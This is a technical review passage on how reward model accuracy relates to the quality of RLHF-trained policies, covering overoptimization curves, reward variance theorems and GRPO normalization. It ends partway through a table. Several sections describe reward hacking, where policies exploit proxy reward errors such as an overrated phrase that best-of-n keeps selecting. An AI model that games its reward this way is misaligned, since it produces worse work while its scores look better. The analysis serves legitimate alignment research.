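Another possible explanation for the paradox is that accuracy tests don't measure how a reward model scores equally good answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of naming a winner at Wimbledon 2019. One popular reward model scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah at −19.3, although both won titles that year. It scored Jack Sock, who didn't win a title, above Farah at −18.8.

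They show that even a reward model that never misranks a better and a worse answer can have this fault. Suppose that the true quality $u$ of an answer is a whole number, and that the reward is

$$r = s\,u+d+\eta,\qquad |\eta|<\frac{s}{2},$$

where $s$ and $d$ are constants for each prompt and $\eta$ depends on irrelevant features such as style. Answers that differ in quality are at least $s$ apart before $\eta$ is added, and $\eta$ can change the gap by less than $s$, so the better answer always scores higher. Two equally good answers still get different scores, and policy-gradient training will push the policy toward the favoured style. Most accuracy tests contain no ties and would give this reward model 100%.

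Viswanathan and colleagues challenge the idea that more varied rewards are better. They argue that variation helps when it separates good answers from bad ones but does harm when it separates equally good ones. They grouped similar scores and gave each group a single reward. On tests of maths and instruction following, policies trained on the grouped rewards were often much better than those trained on the original scores, and never significantly worse.

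It is unlikely to explain all of the T5 results, though. The relevance and factuality models already grouped their scores in this way, because they could give each segment only one of two rewards. Chen and colleagues still reported the same peak at moderate accuracy for them as for the completeness model.

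## How well accuracy predicted policy quality across ten simulated reward models

More accurate reward models usually gave better policies in the most systematic simulation of this question, but accuracy left much of the difference in policy quality unexplained. Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models for *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) and used each in turn as the ground truth for the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Because the judge's score is correct by definition, the simulation avoids a weakness of the T5 experiments, whose judges were wrong 22–30% of the time.

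### A reward model as the ground truth

The method comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its labels.

As they optimized a policy against a proxy, ground-truth reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Simple curves fitted the ground-truth reward well. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they were

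$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how much the proxy's errors reduce it later. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient, and the two methods have different values.) The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, at a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles both the distance and the height. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using samples of up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

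They also varied the conditions:

- Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ under both methods, so they could withstand more optimization.
- More labels helped, but fewer than about 2,000 taught proxies of any size almost nothing. Four passes over the same labels gave no gain over one pass, while four times as many labels helped substantially.
- A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, yet ground-truth reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.
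- A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the ground-truth reward at any given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

They hypothesized that two proxies with the same loss on held-out labels would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size or amount of training data, but found only weak evidence for this.

People may disagree with a simulated ground truth. In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments, the ground-truth model agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories. But in one run, at the point where that model rated the policy highest, 94% of the policy's stories opened with the same line. Someone who read several of them would probably have rated the policy lower.

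### Ninety pairs from ten reward models

Wen and colleagues started all ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and trained them on about 105,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets. They intended the models to differ only in the share of labels flipped. They used each model in turn as the ground truth and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 ordered pairs.

They measured a proxy's accuracy by how often it ranked RewardBench's answers in the same order as the ground-truth model. They then optimized the starting policy, also Llama 3 8B, against each reward model, both by best-of-n with 1,280 answers to each of 2,733 prompts and by PPO with no KL penalty.

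To put the results on a common scale, they defined a normalized drop ratio:

$$\text{NDR}=\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{truth}})-J(\pi_0)}.$$

$J$ is the average ground-truth reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies come from optimizing against the proxy and against the ground truth. If the starting policy averages 0, the proxy's policy 1.5 and the ground truth's policy 2, the ratio is 0.75, meaning that optimizing against the proxy achieved three quarters of the gain from optimizing against the ground truth.

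A higher ratio therefore means a better policy, even though Wen and colleagues call the ratio a measure of regret. Regret in the usual sense is closer to 1 minus the ratio, or 0.25 in the example. They also swap the two optimized policies when they explain the formula, but the positive correlations they report make sense only if the proxy's policy is in the numerator.

### How strong the relationship was

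| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.633 | 0.517 |

Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients both compare the order of the accuracies with the order of the ratios, and equal 1 if the orders match. Kendall's is easier to interpret because it is the share of pairs of reward models on which the two orders agree minus the share on which they disagree. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.656 means that the more accurate reward model had the better result in about 83% of pairs. For PPO, it did in about 73%. Guessing would give 50%.

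Developers usually have to decide whether to pick the most accurate reward model available, and the mean reciprocal rank measures how good that choice is. It would be 1 if that model always gave the best policy, 0.5 if it always gave the second best, and about 0.31 if accuracy did not predict policy quality. The most accurate reward model was usually a good choice, but often not the best one.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the correlation is weaker for PPO because PPO is less stable and moves further from the starting policy. Flipped labels also shrink the gaps between scores, which can affect PPO but not best-of-n.

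Accuracy also could not explain why policy quality changed when two reward models swapped roles as proxy and ground truth. It measures how often the two models agree, so it is the same whichever one is the proxy. The 90 results, two for each pair of models, therefore had at most 45 different accuracy values.

The PPO figure is not very stable. Wen and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.610 for PPO with no KL penalty in their main results, but 0.484 in a separate test of KL penalties with the same reward models. In that test, the correlation rose to 0.669 with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and was 0.627 at 0.1. A moderate penalty may make PPO more predictable, but much of that increase could be chance, since the two results for no penalty differ by 0.126. Over the same range of coefficients, the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.516 to 0.375, so the most accurate reward model became a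 less reliable choice even though the overall rank correlation rose.

### Which answers make a test more predictive

The source of the test's answers seems to have mattered little. Wen and colleagues replaced RewardBench's answers with answers from a single model, and tried four models in turn. Answers from the starting policy, which is the one the developer plans to optimize, gave the highest correlation for PPO (0.648) but the lowest for best-of-n (0.644). The differences between models were mostly small compared with the variation between random samples of answers.

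The quality of the answers in the test pairs mattered more. The researchers sampled many answers to each prompt, ranked them by ground-truth reward, and built tests from pairs drawn from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, accuracy best predicted policy quality when the preferred answer came from the middle of the ranking and the rejected one from lower down. For PPO, it did so when the preferred answer came from near the top and the rejected one from the middle.

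Their explanation is that PPO changes the policy more, so it soon writes mostly answers that would have ranked near the top of the initial policy's answers. From then on, a reward model is useful only if it ranks very good answers above fairly good ones. Tests that mostly pair good answers with bad ones do not measure this. The explanation fits the PPO results better than the best-of-n results, since choosing the best of 1,280 answers also depends on the top of the ranking.

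How well accuracy predicted policy quality also depended on the type of prompt, particularly in maths. With best-of-n, accuracy on maths questions had a correlation of 0.61 with policy quality on maths, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of question. With PPO, accuracy on maths barely predicted policy quality even on maths (0.145), and accuracy on safety questions was the best predictor for four of the five categories, including maths. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO training. When they had GPT-4o paraphrase the test prompts, the correlation barely changed for best-of-n but weakened for PPO as the share of paraphrased prompts grew.

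### Two answers per prompt or more

A test with five answers per prompt allows ten comparisons instead of one. Using all ten raised the Spearman correlation between accuracy and policy quality from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. More elaborate ways of comparing the two rankings of five answers added at most another 0.02. Expected calibration error, which measures how far a reward model's confidence departs from its accuracy, barely predicted policy quality (0.173 for best-of-n and 0.063 for PPO).

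These gains are modest, and for best-of-n, RewardBench's original pairs did better than any of the five-answer tests, at 0.753. With the total number of answers fixed, adding answers per prompt generally helped more than adding prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test grew. A developer who pays for labels cares more about the number of comparisons. When that number was fixed and some labelling errors were simulated, extra answers per prompt helped best-of-n a little and made no significant difference for PPO.

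Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, found a larger benefit with 14 public reward models and maths problems, where correctness can serve as the ground truth. They measured how far each reward model's proxy and ground-truth curves diverged under best-of-n, then checked how well different tests predicted that divergence. The table gives the share of the variance in divergence that each test explained for one of their policies, a maths model based on Mistral 7B. Each test presented one correct solution with one or more wrong ones, and the reward model had to score the correct one highest.

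| Wrong solutions per problem | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| One, from a randomly chosen model | 82% |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | 92% |
| Nine, from randomly chosen models | 94% |
| Three versions of one solution in different styles | 21% |

Adding answers with different mistakes thus helped more than adding rewordings of a single mistake. Kim and colleagues also found that accuracy on tests with several answers predicted best-of-n results better than it predicted PPO results, as in the Llama simulation.

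### What random errors would predict

Wen and colleagues also worked out how accuracy and policy quality would be related if the proxy's only fault were random noise. Suppose the proxy score is $r=r^*+z$, where the ground-truth reward $r^*$ and the error $z$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variances $\sigma_*^2$ and $\sigma_z^2$. The correlation between proxy and ground truth is then

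$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_*}{\sqrt{\sigma_*^2+\sigma_z^2}}.$$

For two random answers, the gap in ground-truth reward and the gap in proxy score are also normal, with the same correlation $\rho$. The proxy ranks the pair correctly when the two gaps have the same sign. Wen and colleagues calculated this probability numerically, but a standard result for normal variables gives it exactly:

$$a=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho=\sin\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big).$$

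The next step uses a formula from Gao and colleagues, in which answers with a proxy score of $c$ have an average ground-truth reward of $\rho^2c$. When the proxy score rises, the ground-truth reward therefore rises on average by only $\rho^2$ times as much. The rest of the gain comes from selecting answers whose proxy scores are too high by chance.

For best-of-n, the normalized drop ratio is $\rho$ for every $n$. Proxy scores are spread $1/\rho$ times as widely as ground-truth rewards, so choosing the top one of $n$ gains $1/\rho$ times as much on the proxy as an ideal choice would gain in ground-truth reward. Multiplying $1/\rho$ by $\rho^2$ gives $\rho$.

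| Accuracy | Share of proxy gain that is real ($\rho^2$) | Share of available gain achieved ($\rho$) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

If errors were like this, two reward models with equal accuracy would give equally good best-of-n results, and more optimization would never lower the ground-truth reward.

The data departed from both predictions. Some pairs of reward models fell well off the expected curve. The ground-truth reward hardly fell as $n$ grew when the ground truth was the reward model trained on unflipped labels. But when the ground truth was the reward model trained with 15% of its labels flipped, the reward fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as proxies in the first case. This meant that the errors either weren't distributed as the formula assumes or weren't independent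 of the answer's quality, which Gao and colleagues had also concluded from their own falling curves.

Independent errors can make quality fall if extreme errors are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved this for heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true quality, the very highest proxy scores are almost all due to error. Selecting for ever higher scores then returns average quality to its starting level. If the independent errors have light enough tails, quality keeps rising, provided it has no upper limit.

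Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that one of the models, Starling 7B, would score too highly. The best example they found was so improbable that a policy writing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13, yet that policy would gain only about 0.02 in reward. Heavy tails therefore seem a less likely cause of the falling curves than errors that depend on the answer, such as a bonus for length that helps at first but misleads later.

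### One rare answer that the reward model overrates

Accuracy can also miss an error because the answers involved are rare in the test. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any average error above zero, however small, there are data distributions for which a reward model with that error can lead to a policy with high regret. For a given distribution, a low enough error does guarantee low regret, but the required level may be far too low to reach.

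For example, suppose that 999 in 1,000 answers from the starting policy have quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model scores them exactly right. The other 1 in 1,000 have quality 0 but contain a phrase that makes the reward model score them 10. The reward model can misrank only pairs that include one of these answers, so its accuracy on random pairs is 99.8%.

Best-of-n picks the worthless answer whenever it appears in the sample:

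| n | Chance that the sample contains the worthless answer | Average quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.80 |
| 32 | 3% | 0.94 |
| 256 | 23% | 0.77 |
| 1,280 | 72% | 0.28 |

Although the reward model is almost perfectly accurate, quality rises and then falls, as in the curves Gao and colleagues measured. Policy-gradient training without a KL penalty could end with a policy that produces only the worthless answer.

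A KL penalty is of limited help. With the KL coefficient at 1, the policy that maximises the penalised objective produces the worthless answer 93% of the time. Raising the coefficient to 2 cuts this to 10% but also prevents most of the improvement in ordinary answers. Average quality is then 0.49, slightly below its starting value.

A test could rule out this error only by showing that the reward model misranks fewer than 0.2% of pairs. This threshold falls as the overrated answer becomes rarer, and some of a language model's possible answers appear less than once in a billion samples, so no realistic test set would include them by chance. Collecting new comparisons from the policy during training is a more practical safeguard, because an overrated answer becomes common in the policy's output once training starts to favour it.

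### How far the correlations generalise

The 90 pairs are not independent, so they provide less evidence for the correlations than 90 independent pairs would. Each reward model appears in 18 of the pairs, nine times as the proxy and nine times as the ground truth, so one PPO run that went badly would affect 18 results. If all 90 pairs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the PPO correlation of 0.61 would run from about 0.46 to 0.73. If they held only as much information as ten independent observations, it would run from −0.03 to 0.90. The right interval is probably in between. For best-of-n, even the interval based on ten observations stays above zero, from 0.23 to 0.94.

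The ten reward models were also unusually alike. They shared a base model, a training set and a training method, and Wen and colleagues arranged the flips so that the share of labels that differed between any two models was just the difference between their flip rates. This isolates the effect of label noise, but it probably makes accuracy look more useful than it is when reward models differ in other ways. Accuracy should predict policy quality best when errors favour no particular kind of answer, as is the case with random flips. A developer choosing between public reward models is comparing models that differ in training data, size and biases.

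Wen and colleagues took some steps in that direction, using only best-of-n. They trained one set of reward models from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and another on between one tenth and all of the training data. The correlation between accuracy and policy quality was much lower when the amount of data varied than when model size did. They also used public reward models to each choose the best of 32 answers, and had GPT-4o grade the choices on MT-Bench. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to make better choices, but the quality of the choices could differ considerably between models with similar scores.

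## Why a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy usually writes, which means its reward variance is low. Noam Razin and colleagues at Princeton University proved this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* and tested it on small language models. The experiments are less clear about what matters besides accuracy. Very low reward variance seems to slow training, but among ordinary reward models, accuracy on the policy's own answers looks like a better predictor of how well the policy trains than variance.

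### How scores push a policy

For one prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the policy writes answer $y$, and let $\bar r$ be the average score of its answers. The reward variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)^2,$$

which equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers sampled from the policy. Because the formula weights each answer by its probability, the same reward model can have a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another.

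To see why variance matters, take a policy with one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each possible answer:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{e^{\theta_y}}{\sum_z e^{\theta_z}}.$$

Real language models share their parameters between answers, but this simple version shows the mechanism. Raising $\theta_y$ slightly increases $\pi(y)$ at the rate $\pi(y)(1-\pi(y))$ and lowers the probability of every other answer $z$ at the rate $\pi(y)\pi(z)$. The average reward therefore changes at the rate

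$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(y)\,r(y)-\pi(y)\sum_z\pi(z)\,r(z)=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big).$$

Training pushes answer $y$ strongly only if the policy already writes it fairly often and its score is far from the average score $\bar r$. The sizes of all the pushes add up to the average distance between a score and $\bar r$, which cannot exceed the standard deviation of the scores, so every push is weak when the variance is low.

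### A perfect ranking with a weak push

Suppose the policy has four possible answers to the bread question, whose true ranking is best, good, plain and wrong. Model A ranks all six pairs of answers correctly, while Model B puts the good answer last and so ranks only four pairs correctly.

| Answer | Probability | Score from A | Push under A | Score from B | Push under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
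| Best | 0.100 | 1.00 | +0.0016 | 1.0 | +0.170 |
| Good | 0.399 | 0.99 | +0.0024 | −1.0 | −0.120 |
| Plain | 0.500 | 0.98 | −0.0020 | −0.8 | −0.050 |
| Wrong | 0.001 | −1.00 | −0.0020 | −0.9 | −0.0002 |

The average score is 0.984 under Model A and −0.700 under Model B. The push towards the best answer is therefore about 0.0016 (0.1 × 0.016) under A and 0.17 (0.1 × 1.7) under B. One update with a step size of 1 would raise the best answer's probability from 10% to 10.01% under A and to 12.5% under B.

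Almost all of Model A's score range separates the wrong answer from the rest, but the policy rarely writes that answer. The variance of its scores is 0.004, compared with 0.33 for Model B, and the wrong answer accounts for 99% of Model A's variance.

Model B's mistake about the good answer even helps here, because it lowers the average score that the best answer has to beat. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) later classified reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial.

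Both models give the best answer the highest score, so with exact gradients, unlimited training and no KL penalty, both would lead to a policy that always writes it. But with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05, the policy that maximises the penalised objective writes the best answer almost every time under Model B and only 13% of the time under Model A. The gaps between Model A's scores are too small to outweigh the penalty for moving further from the starting policy.

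Best-of-n doesn't have this problem. If the sample contains the best answer, both models pick it. If it doesn't, Model A picks the best answer available, while Model B may pick the plain answer over the good one. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that no reward model can do better than a perfectly accurate one under best-of-n.

### The three theorems

All three theorems assume that training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. They also assume that rewards lie between −1 and 1.

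The most general theorem covers any language model that chooses each token with a softmax, as ordinary ones do. Take the reward variance for the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)^{-1/3}.$$

This holds for both the ground-truth reward and the proxy. If the variance is a thousand times lower, the guaranteed minimum time is ten times longer. For a policy with one number per answer, the minimum time grows faster, as one over the standard deviation. The difficult part of the proof is showing that a small initial gradient cannot grow quickly. Razin and colleagues show this by also bounding the gradient's rate of change.

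The theorem gives little idea of how slow training will be in practice. The bound divides by eight times the square of the maximum answer length, or about 2.1 million when that length is 512 tokens, so it is probably very loose. The bound also depends on how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters, and in principle this sensitivity could grow during training and make up for low variance.

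The next theorem applies to policies with one number per answer. For any such starting policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to produce a given improvement, while an almost completely inaccurate one can produce it quickly. The construction resembles the example above. The accurate model's scores all lie in a tiny interval. The inaccurate model gives one very good answer a score of 1 and all the others scores close to 0, in the wrong order. Training with the inaccurate model takes time at most proportional to one over the very good answer's starting probability, provided the KL penalty is small enough.

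Razin and colleagues prove the same gap in training speed for almost any two levels of accuracy, so the more accurate reward model can also be the one that trains the policy faster. They also note that accurate reward models are usually less prone to reward hacking.

The last theorem, also for policies with one number per answer, shows that the best reward model depends on the starting policy. Suppose two reward models each give 1 to a different excellent answer and −1 to everything else. A policy that already produces one of these excellent answers fairly often, but almost never the other, learns quickly from the reward model that favours the answer it already produces. It can take arbitrarily long to learn from the other reward model. The better reward model can therefore differ between two policies that start with the same average quality.

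Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises their variance, but it also amplifies the noise in the gradient estimate. When the true gradient is tiny, an estimate from a few sampled answers may be mostly noise. Razin and colleagues tried rescaling the scores in preliminary experiments and saw the same trends as before.

### The experiment with Pythia-2.8B

Razin and colleagues then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on seven different rewards. They treated ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the ground truth and used it to relabel the preference pairs in UltraFeedback. They trained five proxy reward models on about 33,000 prompts and varied the share of prompts whose answers came from the starting policy. For the other prompts, they kept UltraFeedback's original answers, which other models had written.

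The sixth reward was a flattened version of ArmoRM, with scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This keeps every ranking within a prompt correct but removes nearly all the reward variance on those prompts. The seventh was ArmoRM itself. All seven were put on a common scale, and each was used to train the policy with RLOO in three runs on about 8,300 other prompts.

| Reward | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
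|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened ground truth | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The flattened ground truth improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Early in training, one proxy raised ground-truth reward faster than training on the ground truth itself. This advantage lasted for about one full pass through the prompts, which the training software counts as two epochs. With longer training, ground-truth reward under the proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, as the policy began to exploit their errors. For the same improvement, accurate rewards also changed the policy less, as measured by KL divergence.

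After one epoch, the gain in ground-truth reward had a correlation of 0.834 with variance and −0.507 with off-policy accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.940. The table compares these results with four repeats on the smaller Pythia-1B. The last column averages variance with the mean of the two accuracies.

| Experiment | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy |
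|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | −0.507 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | −0.070 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, rewards rescaled differently | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.033 | 0.808 |
| Pythia-1B, another ground truth | 0.391 | 0.264 | −0.176 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.259 | 0.050 | −0.507 | 0.286 |

The strong correlation with variance appeared only in the main experiment. The correlation with the combined measure was more consistent, except in the last row, where the five proxies had similar variances (0.685 to 0.755).

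### What the correlations can show

These correlations come from very few reward models. The paper's rank correlations are consistent with six data points, so Razin and colleagues apparently left out the ground truth. With six independent points, a 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.834 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. The interval for −0.507 runs from −0.93 to 0.52, so the experiment doesn't show that off-policy accuracy is harmful.

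One of the six points is the flattened ground truth, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but to train a policy slowly. Training with it is close to training with the ground truth on only half the prompts, so the slow progress is unsurprising. However, they found similar trends when they changed the share of prompts flattened or the amount of flattening.

Without that point, the experiment can't separate variance from on-policy accuracy. Across the five trained proxies for Pythia-2.8B, the two have a correlation of 0.999. Training on more of the policy's own answers increased both, so either could explain why some proxies did better than others.

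The ground truth, ArmoRM, is a more natural example of an accurate reward with low variance, but its low variance was partly a result of how the rewards were scaled. Razin and colleagues divided each reward by its standard deviation over all answers to all prompts. About three quarters of ArmoRM's variation was between prompts, because some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the answer. That variation doesn't help the policy choose between answers to the same prompt, but including it in the standard deviation shrank the gaps between those answers. When Razin and colleagues instead gave every reward the same average variance within prompts, the correlation between the original variance and the gain fell from 0.409 to 0.279. Scale may therefore explain part of the effect, though with so few data points the drop could be due to chance.

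### On-policy and off-policy accuracy

Of the five proxies, the one most accurate on UltraFeedback pairs (76.2%) was the least accurate on pairs of the policy's own answers (58.7%). The contrast was greater with Pythia-1B, where proxies trained on only one kind of answer did little better than guessing on the other. The proxy trained only on UltraFeedback answers scored 74.6% off-policy and 55.3% on-policy, while the one trained only on the policy's answers scored 54.6% off-policy and 66.2% on-policy.

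Razin and colleagues found that proxy reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy improved the policy little and tended to cause reward hacking. Policy-gradient training uses the reward model only on answers that the policy generates, so accuracy in ranking other models' answers helps only if it generalizes to the policy's answers.

Two answers from one policy are often close in quality, which makes them harder to rank, so a lower on-policy score doesn't by itself mean that something is wrong with the reward model. Four public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested ranked 80–86% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 64–76% of the pairs from various policies. Comparing several reward models on the same policy's answers is more informative than comparing one reward model's on-policy and off-policy scores.

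On-policy accuracy also goes out of date, because the policy changes during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tests a way to keep the reward model current without new labels. The method periodically retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the policy has become more likely to write. It produced significantly better policies than the baseline methods on summarisation and chatbot tasks, but it requires knowing how likely the starting policy was to write each training answer, which rules out most public datasets with answers from many models.

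Reward variance is easier to measure than on-policy accuracy because it needs no labels. Razin and colleagues estimated it by scoring ten answers to each of 500 prompts.

### Four public reward models on six policies

Razin and colleagues tested the theorem about different starting policies by using four public reward models to train six policies with RLOO, for one pass through the prompts. The table shows the gain in ground-truth reward. From left to right, the reward models scored 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4 on RewardBench. The policies marked "Instruct" are Meta's instruction-tuned versions.

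| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

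The best reward model depended on the policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B gave clearly better results than GRM-Llama-3.2-3B when training Llama-3.2-1B, but clearly worse results when training Pythia-2.8B. Malik and colleagues also found that results depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family. Still, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score was best for four of the six policies, although its lead on one of those four was within the variation between runs.

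High variance did not make up for low accuracy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and its own score rose the most during training. Yet it gave the smallest gain in ground-truth reward for four policies and the second smallest for the other two. This supports Viswanathan and colleagues' argument that variance helps only when it separates good answers from bad ones.

On-policy accuracy predicted the gain in ground-truth reward better than variance did here. Its correlation with the gain, calculated separately for each policy, ranges from 0.28 to 0.93, compared with −0.56 to 0.23 for variance. Each correlation comes from only four reward models and mostly reflects how badly RM-Gemma-2B did. A possible explanation for both experiments is that variance matters when it is very low, and accuracy matters more once variance is above some level.

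### How much of the effect GRPO removes

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying all of a prompt's scores by 0.001 has almost no effect. The flattened ground truth should therefore train a policy about as well as the ground truth itself under GRPO. Razin and colleagues trained policies on the flattened reward with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

GRPO would also remove most of the difference between Models A and B. More than 99% of the time, a group of eight answers doesn't include the wrong answer. Model A's scores for the other three answers have a standard deviation of only about 0.0066, and dividing by this raises the push towards the best answer to roughly 0.21. The same calculation gives 0.30 for Model B, so the hundredfold difference shrinks to a factor of 1.4. With only two answers in a group, the better-scored one always gets +1 and the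 other −1, however close their scores are.

Razin and colleagues also ran GRPO with the four public reward models on three of the policies. GRM-Gemma-2-2B, which had the lowest variance for all three, gave the largest gain on Pythia-1B. On Llama-3.2-1B the four reward models were about equally good.

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, found that increasing reward variance could help even under GRPO. They spread the scores in each group as far apart as possible without changing their average or reversing their order. In four runs for each of two reward models, Pythia policies trained this way reached a higher ground-truth reward than with ordinary GRPO after the same number of steps. GRPO would cancel a uniform stretch of the scores, so the benefit must come from changing the relative gaps between them. The method leaves at most three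 different scores in a group, and removing many of the small differences between answers may be what helped.

When rewards are simply right or wrong, GRPO weakens the effect of low reward variance but doesn't remove it. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, and the push towards correct answers in ordinary policy-gradient training is also $p(1-p)$. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO's average update is the ordinary one divided by the standard deviation, so the push becomes $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With GRPO, a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time therefore gets about a fifth of the push of one that it solves half the time, compared with about a twenty-fifth in ordinary training.

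This changes what training aims for. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO gives extra weight to improvements on the easiest and hardest problems, while Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, counts every gain in success rate equally. In maths experiments by Ge and colleagues, the division helped a 1.5-billion-parameter policy but made no clear difference at 7 billion.

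With a learned reward model, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can do harm because it enlarges errors along with real differences. Suppose Model A's scores also contained random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. For the three common answers, less than 2% of the variance would then reflect true quality. The rest would be error, which GRPO would scale up to full size. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports a test of this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and a Bradley-Terry reward model. Removing the division raised the policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its creative writing score on ArenaHard from 61.1% to 68.1%. Removing it made little difference for maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards.

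*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the reward for recommending an item was the share of people who had named it. When the only successful recommendation in a group of recommendations matched one person out of 40, GRPO gave it as much weight as one that all 40 had named. One policy trained this way became unstable after about 850 steps. Another, trained with a control on length, did as well with this reward as with a simpler one that gave full reward for any match.

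## Which reward errors harm a policy and which help it

A wrong reward can slow a policy's progress, make no difference or even speed it up, depending on how good the answer is and how often the policy writes it. Shang and colleagues proved this for a simplified policy. They then designed an accuracy measure that ignores some harmless errors, but it still predicted policy quality poorly. In experiments on maths problems, some policies improved even when their rewards were random.

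### How a mediocre answer holds up training

In Shang and colleagues' main example, a policy has five possible answers to one prompt. The best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones each have −1. In one version, the policy initially writes the best answer 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50% and each bad one 15%, so its average reward is 0.

The table compares the first push on each answer under the true rewards and under rewards that wrongly give the mediocre answer −1, which lowers the average reward to −0.9. The push is the answer's probability times the gap between its reward and the average.

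| Answer | Probability | True reward | Push | Reward with error | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
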